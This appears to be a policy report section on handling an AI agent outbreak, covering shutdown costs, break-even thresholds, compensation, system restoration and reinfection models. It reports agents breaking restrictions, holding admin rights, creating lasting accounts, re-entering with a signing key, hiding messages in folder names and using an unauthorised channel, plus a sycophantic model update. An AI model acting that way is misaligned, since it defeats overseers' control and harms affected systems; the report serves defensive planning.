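The Hugging Face intrusion shows how hard it would be to tell an accidental outbreak from an adversarial one. OpenAI's agents began working together without anyone planning it, which fits the accidental type, but they also repeatedly broke through restrictions, which fits the adversarial type. About six weeks after the break-in, outside investigators still disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motives, and responders to an outbreak could not wait that long. Watching how agents react to a block wouldn't reveal the type either, because an agent that is only trying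 to finish its task will also look for a way around the block.

Misjudging the type of incident could do harm. In early July, OpenAI treated the damaged package server as an ordinary fault and restarted the tests, and the agents soon got out again. If responders made the opposite mistake and treated an accident as an attack by a hostile AI, they might keep harmless systems offline for weeks.

Responders could act before deciding what caused an outbreak by using circuit breakers to stop the agents and holding any restart to the standard for recovering from an attack. An unexplained outbreak would automatically trigger measures that are easy to reverse, such as isolating machines and closing off network segments prepared in advance. Staff would reconnect systems only after finding out how the agents got in and testing whether they could get in again.

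## What a shutdown would cost and when it is worth it

Cutting the agents off would hurt many people who had nothing to do with them, and so would letting the agents spread. Whoever decides would have to compare the two harms before knowing whether the outbreak was real. The evidence on both harms is rough, but good enough to rule out some shutdowns and support others.

### When large services fail by accident

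In October 2025 a fault in one of Amazon's data-centre regions disrupted thousands of websites and apps for much of a day. The risk-modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. The full cost was probably higher, since many policies don't cover the first several hours of an outage and many small businesses have no policy. The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 did far more damage, costing the largest US companies alone an estimated $5.4 billion.

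Customers who lose one AI service can usually switch to another, as they could in June 2026 when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable and Claude Mythos but kept its older models running. A coordinated shutdown would deliberately remove the alternatives, so the June episode is a poor guide to its cost. A rough minimum is the amount customers normally pay for the suspended services. If those services earned $180 billion a year, for example, the minimum for a ten-day shutdown would be about $5 billion.

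Some of the harm is hard to express in money. In July 2022, a failed network upgrade at the Canadian company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers, stopped debit payments across the country and left some people unable to reach 911. Even the financial cost to hospitals is uncertain. Halstead and Righetti cite two estimates of what the WannaCry worm cost the English health service, £5.9 million and £92 million. Any cut-off plan should therefore list the hospital, payment and emergency-call systems that would stay connected, although agents could keep running on whatever remained online.

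### The November 2026 outages

Several large American systems failed within a week in November 2026. The first was Microsoft 365, including email, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. That outage affected more than 450 million users, according to the Wall Street Journal article *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* (McMillan, 2026). On 13 November, a network malfunction at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide for over four hours. JPMorgan Chase customers had trouble moving money on 16 November, and Apple's services and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) failed the next day.

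*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) gives each organisation's explanation for its outage. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said that AI had not caused the outage. JPMorgan Chase cited a software bug and Apple an internal update. The NSA cited routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked its outage to security patches. After an October alert about flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, some patched systems did "not come back up". Many people suspected a cyberattack, or hurried repairs to flaws that AI had found, but officials confirmed much less, and the government said it had no indication that the outages were connected.

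*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a stronger claim from the Washington Sun, that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed that week's outages on rushed patches. The Sun cited three anonymous people familiar with the talks, and Stanciuc's outlet had not verified the report. Clayton's remark about the NSA is much better evidence, but it covers only one outage.

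Whatever caused the other failures, organisations are under growing pressure to patch. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. At those monthly rates, if one fix in a thousand broke something important, a company that installed them all would go from about two breakages a year to about 17. An outbreak would add to the pressure because every organisation would want to fix its weaknesses at once. The estimated cost of a shutdown should therefore include the systems that defenders would break by patching in a hurry.

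### What government shutdowns cost

Governments have often switched off the internet, usually to control information or protests. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* puts the worldwide cost that year at $19.7 billion, for 212 shutdowns in 28 countries. The total includes social media blocks and slowed connections as well as full blackouts. Top10VPN campaigns against shutdowns, so it has a reason to prefer high figures, though it explains its method.

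The estimate used a calculator from the monitoring group NetBlocks, which uses the size of a country's digital economy, the length of the disruption and the number of people affected. According to We Are Tech Africa's *Africa Suffers $1.11 Billion Loss From Internet Shutdowns in 2025*, the analysts treated a ban on one social network as if it affected every internet user. That probably makes the total too high. Russia accounts for more than half of the total, including $3.73 billion for slowed access to Western websites, a figure that Top10VPN calls an approximation.

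Iran's blackout is a better guide to a national cut-off. It began on 28 February 2026, and traffic with the outside world stayed below 1% of normal for nearly all of the next 52 days, according to RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians*. ASL19, a group that works against censorship in Iran, gives a simple estimate of the cost in *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). It puts the loss at about $40 million a day, based on the digital economy making up about 4% of the roughly $1.02 billion of goods and services Iran produces daily.

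This method wrongly assumes that the digital economy stops completely and that every other business carries on as usual. Iran let selected companies stay online, which reduced the loss. But *Why Iran can't afford to shut down the internet forever* points out that blocking can also disrupt company payment systems, login checks and email. Those losses reach far beyond technology firms, so Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce doubled the direct loss to allow for indirect damage. Another industry official, quoted in Iran Daily's *Shutdown shock*, gave a much lower figure for direct and indirect losses together.

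The Internet Society (2025), a non-profit organisation that promotes internet access, uses a different method. Governments tend to order shutdowns during unrest, which itself damages the economy, so a simple comparison could count damage from the unrest as part of the shutdown's cost. The society's calculator first predicts shutdowns from conflicts, elections and earlier shutdowns, and then estimates how the predicted shutdowns affect output. This works only if elections and earlier shutdowns affect the economy solely by making new shutdowns more or less likely, which is doubtful because an election can make investors hold back even when the internet stays on.

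| Shutdown | Source of the estimate | Cost per day | Share of a day's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, worked example | Internet Society | $8.3 million | 0.03% |
| Italy, hypothetical | Internet Society | about $5 million | about 0.07% |
| Iran, 2026 | Industry official in Iran Daily | $10–15 million | 1–1.5% |
| Iran, 2026 | ASL19 | $40 million | 4% |
| Iran, 2026 | Kolahi, with indirect losses | $70–80 million | 7–8% |

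The highest share is more than 200 times the lowest. The Indian figure is low partly because the formula multiplies the loss by 35%, the share of that year's shutdowns that were national or regional. This reduction is hard to justify for a shutdown already assumed to be total. The Internet Society estimate for Italy also seems far too low, at less than ten cents per person for a day without the internet. For a rich country, a loss of several percent of output is easier to believe, but nobody has tested that figure.

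The daily cost would also rise over time. SBS reports that during an earlier Iranian blackout in January, the government said many online businesses could not survive more than three weeks offline. Exemptions have limited value. A spokesman for Iran's shopkeepers and tradespeople told the Chamber of Commerce that reconnecting a seller is useless if its customers are still offline. Narrow restrictions do much less harm. Jordan limited messaging apps around exam centres for no more than 90 minutes at a time, and the effect was too small for Top10VPN to count.

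A worldwide shutdown would cost far more. ASL19's method gives $13–32 billion a day if the world produces about $115 trillion a year and the digital share of that is between 4% and 10%.

### What waiting could cost

No AI agent outbreak has happened, so the nearest evidence on the cost of waiting comes from worms that destroyed data. Halstead and Righetti estimated this damage for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. They put NotPetya's damage at about $10 billion, roughly ten times WannaCry's.

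The NotPetya figure rests mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues. They found that eight infected companies lost $1.8 billion and that businesses further down their supply chains lost another $7.3 billion, in 2017 dollars. The estimate may be too high because competitors picked up some of the missing sales, or too low because the study left out Ukraine, where three-quarters of the infections occurred. A cruder method, based on a Ukrainian minister's statement, gave only $2.6 billion.

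Halstead and Righetti estimated, with little confidence, that WannaCry cost about $1 billion, by scaling up the losses of the English health service. Their upper limit is $4 billion, which applies NotPetya's cost of about $17,000 per machine to WannaCry's 230,000 infections.

They then asked what the two worms could have done in 2017 without the flaws and limits that restrained them:

| Method | Damage | Main weakness |
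|---|---|---|
| Let WannaCry keep doubling every 1.2 hours for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion | Ignores the defenders' response |
| Apply Ukraine's reported loss of 0.5% of GDP to the whole world | $408 billion | Relies on an unverified official statement |
| Replace 5% of the world's computers at $500 each | $25 billion | Leaves out lost business |
| Use the insurer Lloyd's scenarios for a similar worm | $85–193 billion | The worm arrives by email, and Lloyd's does not explain every step |

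Halstead and Righetti settled on roughly $100 billion in damage. They doubt the much higher figures because damage doesn't keep rising in proportion to infections. A company that has lost a tenth of its computers may already have to close, so losing the rest adds less damage. They also note that the same worms would probably do less damage today because security has improved.

The study focuses mainly on who could build such a worm. The bottleneck is the rare kind of attack that let WannaCry spread without anyone clicking on anything, which the study calls an "elite exploit". The NSA reportedly spent nearly a year developing the one that WannaCry and NotPetya both used. Halstead and Righetti put the chance that a lone professional hacker could develop one within a year at about 0.1%, compared with 95% for the most capable states.

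They surveyed cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records about how AI might change this. Twenty-one people answered in summer 2025, and 17, only four of them experts, answered the following winter. When respondents assumed that AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits with three months' work, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

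The sample was small, and the researchers chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts. The respondents didn't estimate the damage from WannaCry, NotPetya or their worst-case versions, so the $100 billion is the researchers' own figure. The survey took place before the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos became known. The median expert expected AI to reach the survey's threshold in 2031, and the median forecaster expected 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates conservative.

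The Toronto agents spread without an elite exploit, so the exploit bottleneck might not protect anyone from an AI agent outbreak. But agents that need working computers have a reason not to destroy them, and might do less damage per machine than NotPetya did. The $100 billion figure is best treated as a plausible bad case.

### The break-even probability

The earlier break-even rule also works for a cut-off. It is simpler here to count all the damage avoided, *D*, without subtracting the cost of acting, *C*. Acting is then worthwhile, on average, if

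*p* × *D* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the outbreak is real. The following example uses round figures, all of them assumptions:

- Companies suspend AI services and some cloud customers for ten days, at a cost of $5 billion whether or not the alarm is real.
- A real outbreak would do $100 billion of damage if nobody acted.
- A prompt cut-off would avoid $90 billion of that.

Dividing 5 by 90 gives 5.6%, so the cut-off is worthwhile at any higher probability.

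If exactly 5.6% of alarms were real, people would live through 17 false alarms for every real outbreak. That is acceptable by this calculation, but the public might stop cooperating long before the eighteenth alarm. The calculation also leaves out deaths and injuries, which either a shutdown or an outbreak could cause.

Whether a cut-off is worthwhile depends heavily on how much damage the outbreak would do. If the outbreak were as costly as NotPetya, a $5 billion cut-off that prevented 90% of the damage would avoid $9 billion in losses, and the threshold would rise to 56%. If it were only as costly as WannaCry, the same cut-off would do more harm than good even if everyone were certain that the outbreak was real. Early on, defenders may have good evidence that agents are spreading but very little about how much damage they will do. They should set *D* to the average damage across the likely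 outcomes instead of the worst case.

A worldwide internet shutdown, one of the last resorts that RAND examined, would fail this test within about three to eight days, because at $13–32 billion a day it would by then have cost more than the whole $100 billion. It could make sense only against an outbreak far worse than anything in GovAI's study.

Cut-offs may also only partly work. Suspending AI services would have a limited effect on agents that could switch to an open-weight model, for example. The threshold rises in proportion:

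| Share of the $90 billion actually avoided | Damage avoided | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| All | $90 billion | 5.6% |
| Half | $45 billion | 11% |
| A quarter | $22.5 billion | 22% |
| A tenth | $9 billion | 56% |
| A twentieth | $4.5 billion | Never worthwhile |

A cut-off that works half as well as hoped is still worth trying at a fairly low probability. The bigger danger is a drastic measure that barely affects the agents. Vodafone, a network operator that has to carry out shutdown orders, argued in September 2026 that shutdowns often fail to achieve what governments intend.

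### When it pays to wait

Defenders can also wait and investigate, which saves the $5 billion if the alarm is false. Suppose investigating would settle whether the outbreak is real, but the delay would add *L* billion dollars of damage if it were. Acting now is worth 90*p* − 5 on average, in billions of dollars. Waiting is worth *p* × (90 − *L* − 5), since defenders would pay for a cut-off only in a real outbreak. Acting now is better when *p* is above 5/(5 + *L*).

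To estimate *L*, suppose the $10 billion of damage expected even with a prompt cut-off doubles every 30 hours, as infections did on average in the Toronto tests.

| Time until a certain answer | Extra damage if the outbreak is real | Act at once if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | $1.5 billion | 77% |
| 30 hours | $10 billion | 33% |
| 60 hours | $30 billion | 14% |
| 90 hours | $70 billion | 7% |

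Waiting six hours for a decisive test therefore makes sense unless the outbreak is already very likely. Waiting nearly four days is almost never worthwhile once the probability is above the original 5.6%.

Investigations rarely give certain answers, which removes much of the advantage of waiting. If there is a 20% probability that the outbreak is real, acting now is worth $13 billion and waiting 30 hours for a perfect answer is worth $15 billion. If the investigation missed one real outbreak in ten and wrongly confirmed one false alarm in ten, waiting would be worth only $13.1 billion. If it were slightly less accurate than that, acting at once would be better.

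Defenders can often do better by starting the cut-off and investigating while it is in force. The assumed $5 billion cost of a cut-off works out to $500 million a day, so a false alarm would cost about $0.6 billion if companies lifted the cut-off after 30 hours. Waiting the same 30 hours would cost $10 billion in a real outbreak. Acting first is therefore better if the probability of a real outbreak is above about 6%, compared with 33% if a false alarm cost the full $5 billion. In practice the saving would be smaller, because services take time to recover after they are reconnected. Airlines were still cancelling and delaying flights after the four-hour stop in November.

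### Who pays, and why companies may hold back

The people who decide on a cut-off would experience only some of its harms and benefits. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay for RAND, notes that one part of a population may get the benefits of AI while another bears the costs. In Iran, those at risk from the blackout included 300,000 to 500,000 people who worked in small online businesses. Only about 3% of workers in the digital economy had insurance, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran's business leaders warn internet shutdowns costing up to $80mn a day*.

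A company deciding whether to shut down might ignore the damage to other businesses. In the NotPetya attack, about four-fifths of the loss that Crosignani and colleagues measured fell on businesses that depended on the infected companies. Suppose AI, cloud and network companies had to pay the whole $5 billion cost of a shutdown but counted only a fifth of the damage avoided, or $18 billion. They would wait until the probability reached 28%, although a shutdown would be better for society at any probability above 5.6%.

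Companies may also do too little to protect others. An AI company that bans the agents' accounts has dealt with its own problem, even if the agents move to a competitor. Warning the competitor takes staff time and may reveal an embarrassing failure. Faulhaber's CSIS paper observes that private firms own most critical infrastructure in the United States and, with some exceptions, don't have to cooperate with the government. Some have no incentive to share what they know about an attack, and others keep that information confidential because they regard it as their property.

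A provider could also shut down more than it needs to. Service contracts often limit what a provider owes for an interruption to a credit on the next bill. It could therefore suspend thousands of innocent customers because that was quicker than finding the accounts involved in the outbreak, and leave those customers with most of the loss.

### Compensation and legal protection

Compensation could bring companies' decisions closer to the public interest. In the example, if the government repaid four-fifths of the $5 billion, the companies would bear a cost of $1 billion to avoid $18 billion of damage, and their threshold would fall back to 5.6%. But taxpayers would owe $4 billion even for a false alarm, and the companies would have less reason to keep the cut-off small. A government could limit both problems by paying only for suspensions that matched evidence agreed in advance, and only for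 as long as that evidence held up.

Compensation would also have to avoid rewarding carelessness. Under Britain's bird flu rules, the government pays farmers for healthy birds it orders them to kill, but not for birds that are already sick, so a farmer who reports early loses less. A similar scheme could pay organisations for disconnecting clean systems to protect others, but not for systems that agents had already taken over. Companies whose own agents started the outbreak should probably get nothing either. A levy on large AI and cloud companies could cover part of the bill.

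Legal protection would cost the public less than compensation. A company that suspends a hospital's account by mistake may be sued, while one that waits can say it was still investigating. A law could protect good-faith suspensions for, say, 72 hours, if the company recorded its evidence and promptly restored innocent customers. It should not cover gross negligence or a company that ignored a customer's proof of a mistake. Because this protection would not cover customers' losses, it would work best alongside some compensation for them.

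Governments could also make companies liable for damage they could easily have prevented. This would give companies a reason to count harm to strangers, including the four-fifths they might otherwise ignore. But a company might hide evidence that it had known about the agents, or protect itself in court by shutting down far too much. Lower penalties for companies that disclose promptly would reduce the risk of hidden evidence.

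For small businesses, the speed of compensation may matter as much as the amount. A firm that can survive only three weeks without income gains little from a court award two years later. Governments could make a fixed first payment within days, based on tax records from before the outbreak, and settle the exact loss later.

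## Restoring systems to a known-good state

Every day offline costs money, so organisations will want to reconnect as soon as an outbreak slows. If they reconnect while the agents still have a way in, they may have to start recovery again. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment too early "resets the clock", and that agents could leave dormant copies that reactivate once networks return. Recovery therefore means returning each system to a known-good baseline and removing whatever let the agents in before anyone relies on the system again.

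### Protecting the backups and dating the break-in

The first step is to disconnect the backups from the network and stop the automatic deletion of old ones. An agent with administrator control can erase any backup it can reach, and an ordinary backup schedule will eventually overwrite the clean copies. *Recovery and Aftermath* (Perry, O'Connor and colleagues), a guide based on practice at Google, warns that the oldest safe backup may already be gone by the time someone notices an intrusion. Missing copies, changed deletion settings and failed test restores are warning signs.

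Investigators then have to work out when the agents first got in. The 2016 recovery guide from NIST, the US standards institute, advises against starting to restore until they know what the attacker wants and how it keeps its access, because an attacker who notices an early attempt may change methods. Perry and colleagues give the example of a team that rebuilds six machines without knowing how the attacker entered. The attacker sees this from a seventh machine and destroys the rest.

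In an outbreak, it makes sense to isolate machines immediately but wait to rebuild them until investigators understand how the agents keep their access. Establishing the agents' motives could take weeks, but NIST accepts an expert's confirmation that the motive isn't apparent.

A break-in can begin well before the first serious alert, though responders often date it from that alert. OpenAI reports that by the time its package server crashed in July 2026, the agents had held administrator rights for a week and had created a lasting account for themselves. A backup from the day before the crash might have looked safe, but it would have been made after the agents got in. Unfamiliar accounts or files older than the supposed break-in show that the estimated date is too late.

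### Choosing a baseline

An older backup is less likely to contain the agents, but restoring it loses more work. For a company's directory of user accounts, Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* recommends a backup from a few days before the failure.

In a fast-growing outbreak, most infections are recent. If the number of infected machines doubles every 30 hours, a backup made three days before the outbreak's discovery would predate the infection on about 81% of infected machines. A backup made a week before would do so on about 98%. These figures assume steady exponential growth and no earlier intruder. They also apply only at the moment of discovery, so a machine that stayed infected for another month would need a backup more than a month old.

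If the baseline was saved after the agents got in, the restored system will contain their accounts or programs. Staff should therefore restore it on an isolated network first and look for those accounts and programs. They can often combine an old copy of the software with newer business records, as long as they check the records separately.

"Known-good" means something different for each part of a system:

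| Layer | What known-good means | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, the software built into hardware | The manufacturer's current version and safe settings | Compare it with the signed original, using separate equipment | A chip that reports false information about itself |
| Operating system | A fresh installation with current patches | Compare the installation files with the maker's | A flaw in the official version |
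| Software packages | Exact versions from before the attack | Compare fingerprints and build records | Malicious code that entered before the assumed date |
| Cloud settings | Accounts, permissions and network rules that people have reviewed | Compare live settings with a protected copy | Access through a connected outside service |
| Data | Records from before the break-in, plus changes someone can explain | Compare with bank statements, paper records or partners' copies | Small, plausible changes |
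| Model files | The exact files that the owner tested before the break-in | Compare fingerprints with an offline record | Harmful behaviour that training put there earlier |
| An agent's memory and instructions | Instructions that people wrote, and an empty or reviewed memory | Read the instructions and clear the memory | Notes stored somewhere outside the official memory |

A fingerprint here is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.

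A harmful note in an agent's memory can be ordinary text that antivirus software ignores. After OpenAI rebuilt its package server, the agents left new messages in folder names instead of inside files. A company that restored its agents with their old notes could restart the same behaviour. Clearing the memory is safer, but the agents would also lose useful knowledge.

Firmware can be the most expensive layer to restore. In 2015, attackers who cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine also overwrote firmware in equipment that linked control rooms to substations, and engineers had to replace the equipment. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) says the hardware of every compromised system may need to be replaced if a highly sophisticated attacker's methods remain partly unknown. That would be impossible for millions of machines,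 so only the most important ones could be replaced.

### Restoring identity systems and replacing credentials

Identity systems control who can log in and what they can do. Responders usually have to restore these systems first, because other servers depend on them and an agent that still has even one administrator account can retake whatever is restored next.

Many large organisations use Microsoft's Active Directory, whose servers copy changes to one another, so a single bad server can pass its data to the restored ones. Microsoft therefore prefers to switch off all the old servers that can make changes. Staff restore one server for each part of the directory on an isolated network, check its data, and reset the administrators' passwords. They also reset the password that protects the system's login tickets twice, because the directory stores the last two. They add more servers only after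 completing these steps.

If someone overlooks an old server, deleted accounts may reappear. Restoring a backup can also cause a subtler error by giving a new employee's account the same internal number and permissions as an account created after the backup. Microsoft tells administrators to skip 100,000 numbers to prevent this.

The organisation then has to replace every password, key and access token that the agents might have copied. This is difficult because credentials are stored in so many places. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) describes a worm that searches 469 of them. The software company Grafana missed one token, and attackers used it to copy private code, according to Gridinsoft's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages With Signed Malware*. A login with a credential that should no longer work is a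 clear sign that the organisation missed it.

Keys that create other credentials matter most. OpenAI's agents got back in on 19 July with a signing key that let them make new administrator passes whenever they needed one, so deleting suspicious programs and accounts would not have kept them out.

Antipov (2026), in *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём*, reports that in an October 2026 attack, revoking a stolen key could trigger the destruction of files. If staff suspect such a trap, they should switch off the infected machine and copy its disk before revoking the key.

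### Rebuilding machines and closing the way in

Erasing a machine and reinstalling its software is usually better than deleting only the malicious programs people have found, since there may be others. SANS reports that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its environment after the July 2026 intrusion, which suggests that rebuilding can sometimes be faster than investigating.

A rebuild fails if the tools used for it are infected, as when a company reinstalls its laptops from a central server that agents still control. The warning sign is a new machine that shows the same unfamiliar program or connection before anyone has used it. Perry and colleagues recommend rebuilding the central server by hand on a separate network before using it to set up anything else.

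Before reconnecting a machine, staff also have to close the route the agents used. If the agents broke into one web server through a software flaw, and 20 others run the same software, all 21 need the repair. One repair may not be enough, since the agents found a second flaw in OpenAI's rebuilt package server within two days.

### Checking and reconnecting

NIST recommends checking restored systems for traces of the intruder and confirming that the repairs work before putting anything online. SANS distinguishes between proving that nobody tampered with a system and finding no evidence of tampering. Scanning for known traces can only do the second, and it may miss agents that behave differently on each machine. Comparing every file and setting with the baseline gives stronger evidence. Security testers should also retry the original attack and variations on it. Unexplained network traffic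 after a clean scan means the scan missed something.

Reconnection should happen in stages. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. A machine could next connect to a few monitored systems, then to the rest of the organisation, and finally to the internet. At the Toronto speeds, an active agent would take about 43 hours on average to capture another machine. If captures happened at random, about a third of hidden agents would capture nothing in the first two days, but only 2% would capture nothing in a week. A week of observation is therefore much more informative than two days, though it would not expose a dormant agent.

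Someone who missed the incident may also accidentally undo this work by reconnecting an infected machine months later. Perry and colleagues suggest putting a highly visible sticker on each quarantined machine and setting an alarm for its network address.

### When the source of clean software is infected

People need clean software to rebuild their systems. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud began spreading through npm, a public library of JavaScript software packages. When the worm found a developer's login details, it added itself to that developer's packages and published new versions under the developer's name, which could infect anyone who installed them.

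The worm had compromised more than 500 npm packages by late September, according to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025). Some were CrowdStrike's (CERT Coordination Center, *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem*, 2025). CISA advised organisations to use only package versions released before 16 September and to replace all developers' credentials immediately.

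That date was a useful baseline for the first attack, but new versions of the worm kept appearing. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that a worm called ChainDrop reached more than 400 packages in August 2026. The two billion installs measure how widely people use those packages, not how many machines the worm infected. A month later, malicious code that researchers had already documented returned after 111 days and got past npm's scanning, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026).

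Some Shai-Hulud victims could reinfect themselves during recovery. The security firm Sygnia worked with companies that had published infected packages and also used them internally, according to IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026). When these companies rebuilt a system, it could install one of their infected packages. Sygnia advises rebuilding the whole process that produces the software from trusted sources.

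Local copies of third-party software can also be dangerous. OpenAI's agents replaced a trusted item in the package server's temporary storage with their own version under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it, but a team rebuilding from that storage could have installed it. Recovery teams should empty this kind of storage and download the software again from its original source, or use an offline copy from before the attack.

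Digital signatures help, but a file with a valid signature can still be unsafe. The signature shows only that someone with access to a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. A signed build record, called an attestation, adds information about which system made the file.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files in 42 packages from the TanStack project, with attestations that passed every cryptographic check. They had taken over the project's real publishing process and extracted a token that let them sign. The security firm StepSecurity, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, said the attestations met Level 3 of a widely used standard called SLSA. SLSA (2026), the project behind the standard, replied that the build system did not isolate its tasks as Level 3 requires. This objection is reasonable, but anyone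 who checked only the signature would still have accepted the malicious files.

To check a program using reproducible builds, several people build it from the same source code on separate computers and compare the results. If the files match exactly, it is unlikely that one infected build machine added something. But they will also match if the source code is malicious or if everyone used the same infected tool. The safest choice for recovery is usually an older version that independent builders have reproduced and people have reviewed, with security fixes added afterwards.

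### Two large recoveries

NotPetya, malware hidden in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, reached the Danish shipping company Maersk on 27 June 2017. Maersk had about 150 directory servers that copied one another, so each served as a backup for the rest. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which was offline because of a power cut. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *Wired*, the internet connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried a hard drive to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew it to England.

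After restoring its directory, Maersk reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, according to its chairman at the time, Jim Hagemann Snabe. Greenberg reports that up to 600 people worked at the recovery centre. That is about eight machines per person per day, though staff elsewhere also helped. Maersk estimated its losses at $250–300 million.

Maersk was lucky that its surviving server had been offline during the NotPetya attack, which was good evidence that the malware had not touched it. A server that stayed online through an AI agent outbreak might look healthy and still contain an agent's account. An agent might also study the recovery as it happened, whereas NotPetya had already done its damage by the time Maersk was recovering.

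CrowdStrike's faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing before they could receive the fix. Someone had to start each of these in a recovery mode and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, they also had to enter a long recovery key.

Repairing 8.5 million machines by hand at 15 minutes each would take about 2.1 million hours, or about 44,000 people working eight hours a day for six days. Some machines recovered after repeated restarts, which reduced the work. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July.

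An AI agent outbreak on as many machines would require much more labour. At Maersk's rate of about one machine an hour, rebuilding them would take more than 8 million hours, not counting the time needed to investigate how the agents got in and replace credentials. Services also don't recover as soon as the machines restart. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days in 2024, partly because its crew-scheduling system had to catch up with the changes.

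### Rolling back a model

An AI company can also restore an earlier version of a model, which is called a rollback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. Two days later the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

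The rollback was quick because OpenAI had kept the old version and controlled the servers. The update had done well in the company's main evaluations, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Because a model can pass its tests and still behave badly, an earlier version is known-good only for the behaviour that people have tested or observed.

Deciding how far back to go may also be hard. OpenAI trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack while its agents were using the unauthorised message board. If that experience taught the model to look for such channels, a version saved late in training could do the same. OpenAI would need a version saved before the message board appeared, or would have to retrain the model.

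A company that restores an earlier model changes only the answers from its own servers. Any copies of the newer model that agents have made on other machines will keep running, and so will open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Even agents that use the hosted model would keep their harness, stolen passwords and notes, so the earlier version might carry on with the same task. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected model files into restricted storage and removed the other copies it could find, but it could not have done that on strangers' machines.

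### Which sectors should return first

Power companies use telecoms to control the grid, and telecoms companies need electricity. Cloud companies need both services, and power and telecoms companies may depend on cloud services and outside software suppliers to repair their systems. If each waited for the others to recover first, none could begin its own recovery.

When Rogers' network failed in Canada in 2022, its engineers needed that network to reach the equipment they were trying to repair, and many staff used it for their phones. An independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator found that the engineers took about 14 hours to identify the cause.

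Each sector needs a small core that can restart by itself. Some power stations can start without electricity from the grid, which engineers call a black start. After the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, workers restored power within hours by operating switches by hand, long before they had repaired the control systems. NIST's general guidance covers office systems better than industrial ones, but in May NIST (2026) published a draft guide to recovering industrial control systems.

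A sensible order of restoration would be:

| Stage | What to bring back | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergency calls, urgent hospital care, water, and responders' communications | People may die without them, and they can run for a while on generators, radio and paper |
| 2 | Power control and the main telecoms networks, restarting in small sections together | Each needs the other |
| 3 | Basic cloud systems, and the suppliers of operating systems, security software and packages | Other organisations need them to rebuild |
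| 4 | Payments, fuel, food, medicines and essential government services | Shortages get worse with each day offline |
| 5 | Other businesses, in groups | Staff can stop if agents reappear |
| 6 | General AI services, large groups of GPUs that nobody needs urgently, and neglected household devices | Agents could use them to run models or hide |

Gruetzemacher lists governance, digital infrastructure, financial institutions and supply chains as restoration priorities. Power needs to be restored before most of these. Software suppliers also need to be restored early, although few customers would notice their absence on the first day. They should face the strictest checks before reconnecting, because one infected update could reach thousands of organisations that had just rebuilt their machines.

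The stages can overlap. A region that has checked its systems shouldn't have to wait for another region to finish, and a factory could run on its own closed network before its suppliers are back online. Responders will need some GPUs early to run their own models. They should keep these GPUs on a separate network until the other GPU machines nearby have passed their checks.

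## Whether recovery holds when the attacker keeps adapting

Rebuilding a machine removes the agents from it but doesn't necessarily stop them from coming back. If they can, the outcome depends on whether people clean machines faster than the agents capture them. Adding one term to the earlier spread equation describes this race:

*di/dt* = *β* · *i*(1 − *i*) − *δ* · *i*

As before, *i* is the infected share of vulnerable machines. The infection rate *β* (called *K* in the earlier equation) is the number of machines a copy would capture each day if all its targets were still clean. The cleaning rate *δ* is the share of infected machines that people clean each day. If machines stay infected for ten days on average, *δ* is 0.1.

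Epidemiologists use this equation for diseases that leave no immunity. It also suits computer viruses, according to *The structure and function of complex networks*, because a computer cured by antivirus software can catch the same virus again. *Analysis of Contagion Dynamics with Active Cyber Defenders* (2023) applies the equation to malware and uses the cleaning rate to represent defences such as recovery software and intrusion detection.

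The outbreak dies out if *δ* is greater than *β*. If *β* is greater, the infected share settles at 1 − *δ*/*β*, the level at which people clean machines as fast as the agents capture them.

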